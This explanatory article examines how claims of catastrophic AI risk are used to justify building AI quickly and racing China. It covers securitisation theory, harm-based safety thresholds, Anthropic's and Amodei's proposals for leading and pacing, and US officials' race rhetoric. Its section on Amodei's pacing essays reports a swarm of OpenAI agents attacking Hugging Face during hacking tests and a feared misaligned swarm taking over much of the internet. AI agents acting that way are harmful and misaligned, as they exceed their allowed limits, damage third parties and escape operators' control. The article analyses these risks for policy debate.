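# Catastrophic-risk claims as a justification for deploying AI and for racing rivals

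## Catastrophic risk, arms races and safety thresholds explained

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that causes mass deaths or comparable damage. Laws and company policies set different thresholds for what counts. The usual examples are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons built with an AI system's help, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Companies, governments and their critics all cite such events when they argue about the pace of AI development, but they disagree about whether the possibility of a catastrophe can justify building or deploying AI faster.

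A danger is ordinarily a reason to slow down, so a claim of catastrophic risk needs further premises to justify speed. These usually come from the arms-race argument, that one must build or deploy a technology quickly because a rival otherwise will. The argument has three premises: somebody will build the dangerous system anyway, the outcome will be worse if the rival builds it first, and one's own hurry adds less danger than it removes. A person could believe that AI might kill millions of people and still reject any of these premises. Much also depends on the lead (the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability) and on what the leader does with that time.

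Some people argue that careful developers should lead AI development, because otherwise careless ones would decide how it is done. Others argue that losing the race to a rival state would itself be the catastrophe. Opponents of racing reply that the risk is too large to justify racing, no matter who is ahead. Still others, many from safety engineering, argue that talk of catastrophes and races has displaced older safety standards based on measured harm.

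### Two meanings of "existential"

Philosophers and AI researchers use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that also covers disasters humanity would recover from, such as a pandemic that killed fifty million people. Politicians also use "existential" for threats to the survival of one nation.

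The best-known text about the danger AI poses to humanity is the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories, who included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The statement does not name any country or propose any measures.

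The two meanings support different policies. If AI endangers humanity, a rival country shares the danger and has its own reason to accept limits, and an accident in one country's laboratory threatens everyone. If the danger is to one nation, the rival is its source, and a treaty that slows both sides looks attractive only if it leaves that nation secure. A speaker can switch meanings mid-argument, citing human extinction to show how much is at stake and then proposing a remedy based on national rivalry. This is not always a mistake, since a rival's victory might make extinction more likely. But that is a separate claim about how the rival would behave, and the speaker needs evidence for it.

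### Securitisation

Political scientists use the word "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory at length in 1998. In a speech or policy document, a reader can look for the thing threatened (the "referent object"), such as a nation or humanity, and a speaker with enough standing to be heard, perhaps a minister or a prominent scientist. The reader can also look for an audience, which can accept or refuse the claim, and an exceptional measure that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or the suspension of a rule.

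With AI, an exceptional measure can either speed up development or slow it down. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An international agency with the power to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would also be an exceptional measure, but it would probably slow development.

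Securitisation theory does not assess whether a threat is real. A successful securitisation shows only that the audience found the portrayal of a threat persuasive. Speakers can securitise real dangers as well as imaginary ones, so calling a claim about AI "securitising" does not refute it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied the theory to 25 speech acts from the United States in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. The speech acts came from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and the press. The researchers tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together, and then read the passages in context.

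The study of 25 texts distinguishes threat-based from risk-based language. Speakers using threat-based language describe a direct danger to something valued, usually from an identifiable enemy, and can use it to justify secrecy or unconstrained action in the name of survival. Those using risk-based language describe conditions that could lead to harm, often with no enemy at all, and can use them to justify precautions such as safety margins. A third category is ordinary politics, in which people treat AI as one more thing to regulate and trade off against other goods. Two of the texts fell into this category.

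Two official documents show the contrast best. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report also refers to China 696 times. Across all the texts, "regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to institutional mandates, as defence and security bodies tend to emphasise threats. They also considered whether it depended on the party in power, but found too few examples to say.

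Most of the technical texts in the sample described humanity as under threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was an exception, with the free world as the object to protect and China as the main rival. The researchers classed the Statement on AI Risk as threat-based, citing its reference to extinction and its comparison with nuclear war. That classification is debatable, because the statement names no enemy and also compares AI risk with pandemics, which governments do much of their work against through fairly routine public health measures.

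The researchers selected the texts themselves, so the study is better evidence that these kinds of language exist than of how common they are. Counting codes also cannot establish whether an audience accepted the claim, and the theory requires that acceptance.

A national framing can still produce measures that protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears biological attack and makes AI developers add safeguards, which also lowers the risk abroad. A government might likewise order companies to protect their model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from China, which would also keep the weights from terrorists. But the same framing can lead states to militarise AI, to take less care, or in extreme cases to strike a rival's data centres before it gains an insurmountable advantage. In their analysis, the outcome depends less on whether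 the speaker invokes the nation or humanity than on how the speaker frames the threat and which measure follows.

### Risk tolerance and harm-based thresholds

Safety engineers ask how safe a dangerous technology must be to be safe enough. They start from risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society is willing to accept for a given benefit. A harm-based threshold expresses this tolerance as a probability or amount of harm, such as deaths per person per year, above which a system may not operate.

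In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute trace the practice to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. They stress that in Starr's work, experts estimate how large a risk is and how it might be reduced, but whether the risk is tolerable is a question of public values that experts do not settle in a democracy.

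Engineers distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the annual probability that a given person dies from the hazard. Societal risk, in the sense Khlaaf and Myers West use, is the probability of an event with many deaths. Suppose a million people live near each of two plants. The first plant kills one resident a year on average, in small accidents. The second has a one in a million chance each year of killing all of them at once. Every resident faces the same individual risk, one in a million per year, and the expected number of deaths is the same for both plants, but only the second could kill a whole city's population at once.

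Older work sometimes defines societal risk differently. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a note from the research organisation RAND, defined it as the sum of the risks to all affected individuals. The two plants are equal by that definition. The choice of definition matters a great deal for AI because the events in dispute are mostly of the second plant's kind.

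Starr also wrote about how societies value harm. In what he called an individual value system, each further day of one person's disability is worse than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he thought that autocracies and military organisations relied heavily on a societal scale, with the regime's welfare in mind, while democracies mixed the individual and societal scales.

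Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an operator that meets a numerical risk limit must still keep reducing the remaining risk until a further reduction would take far more money, time or effort than the added safety is worth. A plant within its limit can therefore still violate ALARP if its owner has skipped a cheap safety improvement.

Governments have sometimes put these questions to the public directly. After the inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the national safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk to workers and the public. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (1988), issued its guidelines two years later and revised them in 1992.

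### From a tolerated rate to a safety integrity level

Once a society has set the accident rate it will tolerate, engineers can work out how reliable a protective device has to be. They grade the required reliability in safety integrity levels (SILs). The levels below are those given by Khlaaf and Myers West, where a "demand" is an occasion when the device has to work.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
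|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Take an invented chemical tank that overfills 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Each overfill would release poisonous gas unless an automatic valve closes. Suppose that society tolerates such a release at a rate of 2 in 100,000 per year. The permitted failure rate of the valve is the tolerated rate divided by the rate at which the hazard arises:

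0.00002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0002

The valve may therefore fail at most 2 times in 10,000 demands, so it must make releases 5,000 times rarer than overfills, which is a level 3 requirement. If the tank overfilled every year instead of every ten years, the same tolerance would require a 50,000-fold risk reduction, which is level 4.

The engineers still have to show that the real valve is this good. TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) checks that a system meets its specification and works safely in its intended use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. The figure of 2 in 100,000 has to come from an earlier decision about how much risk to tolerate, because neither TEVV nor a safety case produces it.

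### Starr's limits for nuclear power

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed two such figures. The upper bound was about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, which he equated with the risks people normally accept in routine living. The design target was 10⁻⁸, about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. He left the gap between them as a margin for uncertainty, since engineers could estimate a plant's risk only by probabilistic analysis of its design. He also proposed that people living near a plant receive compensating benefits, counted as part of the plant's operating costs.

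The article's abstract equates 10⁻⁸ with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the passage, including the error. Starr probably intended 10⁻⁸, since Solomon and Nelson also give that as his goal and say his upper limit is 10,000 times higher.

They thought the gap was too wide and might cancel the benefit of having a number. Their wider survey of about 90 proposed criteria suggests that nuclear safety limits were not settled in this period. The criteria for individual risk ran from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year, so Starr's two figures were at opposite ends of the range. Proposals that differed by orders of magnitude could have equally plausible justifications, and none of the proposals dealt adequately with uncertain data. The nuclear industry did, however, have published numbers that outsiders could compare and criticize.

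A limit on individual risk is also poorly suited to extinction. An annual extinction risk of 10⁻⁴ would only just reach Starr's upper bound for any one person, but with eight billion people alive, it would mean an expected 800,000 deaths a year and would also endanger all future generations. Starr was writing about a hazard that fell chiefly on a plant's neighbours, so applying his numbers to AI requires a further decision about societal risk.

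### Capability thresholds

AI developers mostly use another kind of limit, the capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Developers publish these thresholds, and the safeguards tied to them, in policies called frontier safety frameworks. A typical threshold might be that a model gives a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. That help is measured as uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already have.

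Such a threshold usually specifies neither a probability of harm nor a number of deaths. Estimating expected deaths per year from uplift also requires knowing how many people attempt an attack, how often they get past the model's safeguards, and how many people a successful attack kills. Tests of a model's ability provide little of this information. Khlaaf and Myers West object that developers' safety claims refer to "large-scale catastrophe" without quantifying or defining it. They consider this part of what they call safety revisionism, the replacement of established safety methods and terms with looser ones.

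The missing numbers also have an innocent explanation. An engineer can test a valve thousands of times and count the failures, but there is no comparable record of attacks with AI-assisted weapons. A capability threshold lets a developer act before anybody is hurt, but the public cannot learn from it how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

### How to test a claim of displacement

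Anyone who says that talk of catastrophe or of a race has displaced a safety standard is making a causal claim. Four questions help to check it.

To show that catastrophic-risk framing displaced a safety threshold, one must point to a written standard that was in force at the time. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves observe that governing bodies have yet to agree on a risk tolerance for AI. Where no limit existed, the framing could not have displaced one. It may have prevented one from being set, but that is harder to prove.

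An agency may repeal a rule, narrow it, grant exemptions or stop paying for its enforcement. It may also rename an office or programme without changing the duties.

The reason stated in the order, statute or revised policy that made the change is better evidence than a speech by someone who did not write the text. If the text cites a foreign rival, that supports the claim of displacement. If it cites only cost or duplication, the claim needs other evidence, such as drafts or testimony.

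The change could have other explanations. A new government may have promised deregulation across the board, companies may have lobbied against the expense, or the old rule may have worked badly. An official who wanted the rule gone for other reasons may also have used China as a pretext. Looking at similar rules in industries where nobody talks of a race can help test these explanations. If those rules were dropped at the same time, the race probably explains less than critics of the race suppose.

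## The case for careful developers to lead

Several leading AI developers treat the danger of the technology as a reason to be at the front. In its strongest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so a careful developer that stays out does not prevent it.
2. Some of the remaining builders would take less care, or would use AI to repress people.
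3. The developer in the lead can set norms for the others and can afford to spend time on safety.
4. Careful developers in democracies should therefore lead.

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can still accept this argument, because it compares two dangerous futures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless developer leads and 10% if a careful one does. A careful developer that is sure to lead halves the risk by joining the race. But joining does not guarantee the lead, and an extra competitor may make everyone hurry. If the hurry adds 5 percentage points in both cases and the careful developer has an even chance of leading, the risk is the average of 15% and 25%, which is 20%, the same as if it had stayed out. The argument therefore depends on how likely the careful developer is to lead and how much its entry speeds up the others.

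### From OpenAI's charter to *Situational Awareness*

OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, said in its 2018 charter that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI capability because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This promise is consistent with the argument, which requires only that the leading developer be careful.

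Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a more safety-focused alternative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that people used to imagine AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought instead that the chance depended on the choices of those who build and govern AI, so a company that built it carefully, published its safety methods and argued for regulation could lower the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own.

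So two companies with similar stated concerns became direct competitors. Whenever people who distrust the existing developers act on the argument, they add another developer to the race, and outsiders can't use the argument to tell which developers are careful.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted America to hold a comfortable lead over China in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thought a lead of a year or two would let America slow down at the most dangerous moments, but a lead of a couple of months would not. He also warned that American laboratories guarded their secrets too poorly to keep a lead.

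Anthropic was applying this argument to countries by February 2025. In its statement on the Paris AI summit, it named "the need for democracies to keep the lead" as a central topic for the next summit, alongside AI's risks and economic effects.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic developed this position in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. The company wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in the capability of their best models by 2028. It estimated that the American lead was then several months or more, and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain.

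In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American companies release a much stronger model in 2028 and China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to write the rules for advanced AI. In the other scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months. China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheaper systems to much of the world.

Anthropic expects the race between American and Chinese laboratories to depend mostly on computing power. American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips and to the machines for making them. One analysis that the company cites expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories have nevertheless stayed close, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to chips they use remotely in foreign data centres. Current law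 doesn't stop remote use because it covers only the sale of chips. Anthropic also accuses the laboratories of "distillation attacks", in which they collect an American model's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts and train their own models on them. China's Commerce Ministry has dismissed similar accusations from American agencies as groundless and called distillation common in the industry, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

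The company asks the US government to close gaps in chip controls, make clear in law that distillation attacks are illegal, and promote exports of American AI. It also wants democracies to adopt AI faster at home, because a country with slightly weaker models could still gain the advantage by using them more widely. This last request has little to do with safety. Faster adoption does not make a model more reliable, and it gives developers another reason to release early.

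Anthropic itself warns about such pressure. In a neck-and-neck race, it argues, companies in both countries would probably release models sooner and skip prudent tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead is supposed to relieve both problems. (Whether leads have this effect, and whether Chinese laboratories really take less care, are separate empirical questions.)

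The warning also applies to competition within the United States. In the scenario Anthropic prefers, a small number of American laboratories share the frontier, so each would still have close rivals even if China were two years behind. None of them slows down in that scenario, and the American lead keeps growing. A national lead gives the companies time for safety work, but they need some further reason to use it that way.

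The meaning of a lead in months is also unclear. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that one country can have the best model on benchmarks while another has better robots, factories or cyber defences. He thinks a gap matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. Anthropic treats adoption and distribution as separate fronts of the competition, but its target of a 12 to 24 month lead refers only to model capability.

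### Amodei's turn to pacing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression. He worried about repression in democracies too, and asked for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He also wanted government to be able to block dangerous models after independent tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but he did not yet ask the industry to slow down.

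Amodei did so in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons for the change. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

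Amodei saw little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors that agree to slow down may violate competition law, so this step needs the government's help. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the help he wants as an antitrust waiver.

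The final step is coordination with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify.

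China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and President Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported. China and the United States have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

### How much time a lead buys

According to Bauschard, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. Amodei thinks the Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies take care to avoid, and that even if they escaped those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily.

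Under this condition, the length of a lead limits the time for safety work. In Part 2, Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That source is a partisan repost and weak evidence for his exact wording. If the figure is right, the present lead is too short for the extra year or two he wants. The remaining time would have to come from a longer lead or from an agreement under which China also slows down.

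He therefore asks for tighter chip controls as well as a slowdown. The two aims can be compatible, although The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension between them. If safety work delays American developers by six months and chip controls delay their Chinese rivals by a year, the American lead grows by six months. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Astral Codex Ten argues that America's advantage in chips is worth one to two years and that safety rules would use up very little of it.

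The Indian Express reports that Amodei hopes a wider lead over the next three to five years will make China more willing to negotiate limits. But he expects dangerous swarms of agents within a year, so any protection in the meantime has to come mainly from domestic rules and the companies themselves.

### Five principles for legislation

Amodei turned to those rules in Part 2, published on 30 November 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

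1. Companies assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
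4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can stop the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety has not improved to match.

He prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no values for them. Like the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks, they would also leave open how much harm is tolerable.

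The waiting period is a large change from May. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic expected AI models to help build their successors and so turn an advantage in chips into a lasting lead. Amodei now wants the law to slow that process. If the rule applied only in the United States, American developers would lose some of the speed Anthropic had been counting on, which gives them a strong interest in a similar limit for China.

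Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for Congress. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on stronger ones. That is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone, and smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

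Amodei still rejects a pause. In Part 2 he calls it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first of these reasons depends on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his objection to a pause is a practical one about verification and rivals. If not, his case for continuing rests on the benefits and on his confidence in safe development. The blogger finds no explanation of why Amodei has that confidence or how Anthropic would discover that it was misplaced.

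### The race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that a careful company shows a safety practice is workable, and its rivals copy the practice because they compete for the same people and customers. He says the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

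In a recent example, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The effect of these promises is less certain. thezvi says that neither company has given evaluators the full access that "employee-like" implied, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

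Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for being first, because a company could stay slightly behind the best models, keep most of its influence and put less pressure on its competitors. Amodei argues that Anthropic's record justifies its choices overall, but he doesn't estimate how much influence the lead adds or how much it speeds up the others.

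thezvi makes the objection more bluntly. Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and other companies follow it in both. If the best safety practices were good enough, this might be a fair exchange. He thinks that they are nowhere near good enough.

The mechanism also works less well on Chinese rivals than on American ones. Chinese laboratories mostly hire from a different pool and are less affected by what American customers want. A democratic government that wants to influence them has to rely more on diplomacy or control of the chip supply.

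### Building a model and releasing it

Developers who can justify building a powerful model still need a separate argument for selling access to it. They could train the model, study how it misbehaves and publish the safety lessons without offering it to the public.

Cybersecurity provides the clearest case for early access. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. The partners could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic says the Firefox web browser's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Anthropic sells the model, and the figure counts repairs rather than prevented attacks, but it suggests that early access can help defenders a good deal.

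The benefit depends on keeping the model away from attackers. Defenders have until a rival builds a similar model, or the developer releases its own widely, to find and repair their weaknesses, so a longer lead gives them more time. This is a reason not to release the model to the general public early, whereas Anthropic's case for rapid adoption favours spreading American AI as widely as possible. If a model is very good at hacking, its developer may have to choose between giving defenders more time and spreading the model quickly.

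Biology is less promising than software, because a software company can often fix a flaw and send the correction to its users within days, but human bodies can't be fixed this way. Amodei himself notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in severe biological threats. The success of Project Glasswing is therefore weak support for releasing, even to a limited group, a model that could help people design pathogens.

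Deployment also pays for research and for the computing power needed to stay at the frontier. Anthropic says it wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. A developer that accepts this reasoning has a financial motive to find each new model safe enough to sell.

### The charge of commercial self-interest

Critics doubt that a company with so much at stake can judge when AI development should slow down. Anthropic filed a confidential draft for a share offering in early June 2026, the same month *Policy on the AI Exponential* appeared. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out while the company was preparing the offering, and Part 2 came out after the company's Nasdaq debut in November.

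In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But in a companion note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the offering, and argues that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself.

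Others fear that Anthropic's proposals would keep competitors out. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that rich incumbents could afford heavy regulation and new companies could not. Amodei would exempt companies that are not near the frontier, so a start-up would face the rules only once its models became very capable. That answers part of the objection, but the start-up would still face the heaviest costs just as it began to threaten the leaders.

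Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. He rejects the idea that public fear of AI is a marketing problem, and says he has a duty to be open about the risks. His record also offers some defence against the charge of opportunism, because in 2023, three years before the offering, he told the Senate that people could misuse AI on a grand scale and asked for mandatory tests and audits.

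A financial motive for a claim about danger is a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not share the motive, though it does not make the claim false. It also helps to ask which of Anthropic's proposals would hurt its own business. Chip controls and laws against distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and government support for American AI exports would bring it customers. An industry-wide limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve the current ranking of companies, with Anthropic near the top.

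Other proposals would burden Anthropic. Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop the company's training runs and releases. In passages that thezvi quotes from Part 2, he opposes a federal law that would prevent states from setting stricter rules in most areas, and says that complying with AI regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted a law that suited it would probably ask for both protections.

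The training delay also looks costly, but outsiders can't easily measure the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report from the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The rise followed a volatile first week of trading, so it is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay.

Karpf's complaint about enforcement may have affected the argument more than his complaint about motive, since Amodei's later proposals partly address it. In September Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. By November Amodei was asking for legal powers to block models and writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Until Congress grants such powers,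 the companies choose their evaluators and can pay them. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture for this work at $1 billion over five years.

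## The case that losing the race is the catastrophe

Senior members of the Trump administration also talk about AI as a matter of survival, meaning the survival of the United States. They think the worst outcome is China getting ahead, and that people who warn about the technology itself are exaggerating or even helping Beijing. Anthropic also wants a long American lead, but it disagrees with them about whether AI itself is dangerous enough to justify slowing down.

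### From opportunity to survival

Vice President JD Vance gave an early, milder version of this argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry, and the United States did not join a statement that more than 60 nations signed (The Associated Press, 2025).

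*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance as saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Vance also accused foreign adversaries of using AI to censor speech and watch their citizens. But his main concern was lost growth, and he did not say that a Chinese lead would destroy the United States.

The White House described a race for global dominance in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan also told agencies to test frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

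Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in 2026. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said at an event in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

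President Trump took up the theme five days later, when a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He conceded without giving details that some regulation was necessary, but said "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen". At the end of the month he told a White House audience that the race would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place.

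In securitisation theory, this is threat-based language, with the nation as the thing to protect and China as the enemy. The audience was largely domestic. The Straits Times took Bessent's remarks to be aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. Trump had warned in August that this opposition could give China the upper hand. Appeals to national survival therefore served, among other things, as an argument in local disputes about land and electricity.

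### How the argument works

Officials have mostly made this case in speeches, interviews and posts, so some of the reasoning has to be inferred. It starts from the claim that AI will decide military and economic power. According to El Financiero's *EU advierte que 'no habrá pasado mañana' si China toma delantera* (2026), Bessent said that if China pulled ahead, even America's defence budget, which he put at $1.5 trillion, would no longer protect the country. He did not explain why, but presumably a country with far better AI could break into its rival's networks, design weapons faster and outgrow it economically.

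Another premise is that a lead compounds, but a lead in capability is easy to confuse with a lead in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capability doubles every year in both countries and America is one year ahead. America scores 2 when China scores 1, and five years later it scores 64 when China scores 32. The gap in capability has grown from 1 to 32, but China still reaches each level a year after America. This remains true if progress accelerates, as long as both countries follow the same path.

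America can lengthen its lead in time only if it has an advantage that China lacks, such as more chips, and stops its methods from leaking. Even a constant lead could become more dangerous, because if progress were very fast, a year's progress might be enough for the leader to disable the other side's forces.

The last step is that regulation slows developers down. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. A two-year pause would plainly erase a one-year lead. But a duty to report accidents might add only some paperwork, so this premise is a much stronger objection to some rules than to others.

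Bessent also undercut the argument on the day he made it. El Financiero reports that he said in Dallas that China could never overtake America because its companies only copied American models, and copying a classmate's homework never earns a higher mark. The same day, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. If Chinese progress depends on copying, an American pause would slow Chinese laboratories too, because they would have less to copy. If they can make advances of their own, a pause is riskier, but then Bessent cannot be sure that China will never overtake America.

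People who accept the whole argument can easily come to see the warnings as harmful, because if the feared disasters will not happen, the warnings only cause delay, and delay helps China. Trump said as much in his "SICK conspiracy" post of 14 September, quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), and told "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. Vance was more measured, saying that when so many AI companies beg for regulation, it feels like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*.

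Critics of Anthropic share Vance's suspicion. But a warning can be true even if Beijing welcomes it.

### Survival without extinction

Bessent used "no day after tomorrow", a phrase that would fit human extinction, to describe the defeat of one country, which its citizens would presumably survive. The phrase makes national defeat sound as bad as the end of the world, and if "nothing else would matter", almost any harm from racing looks acceptable.

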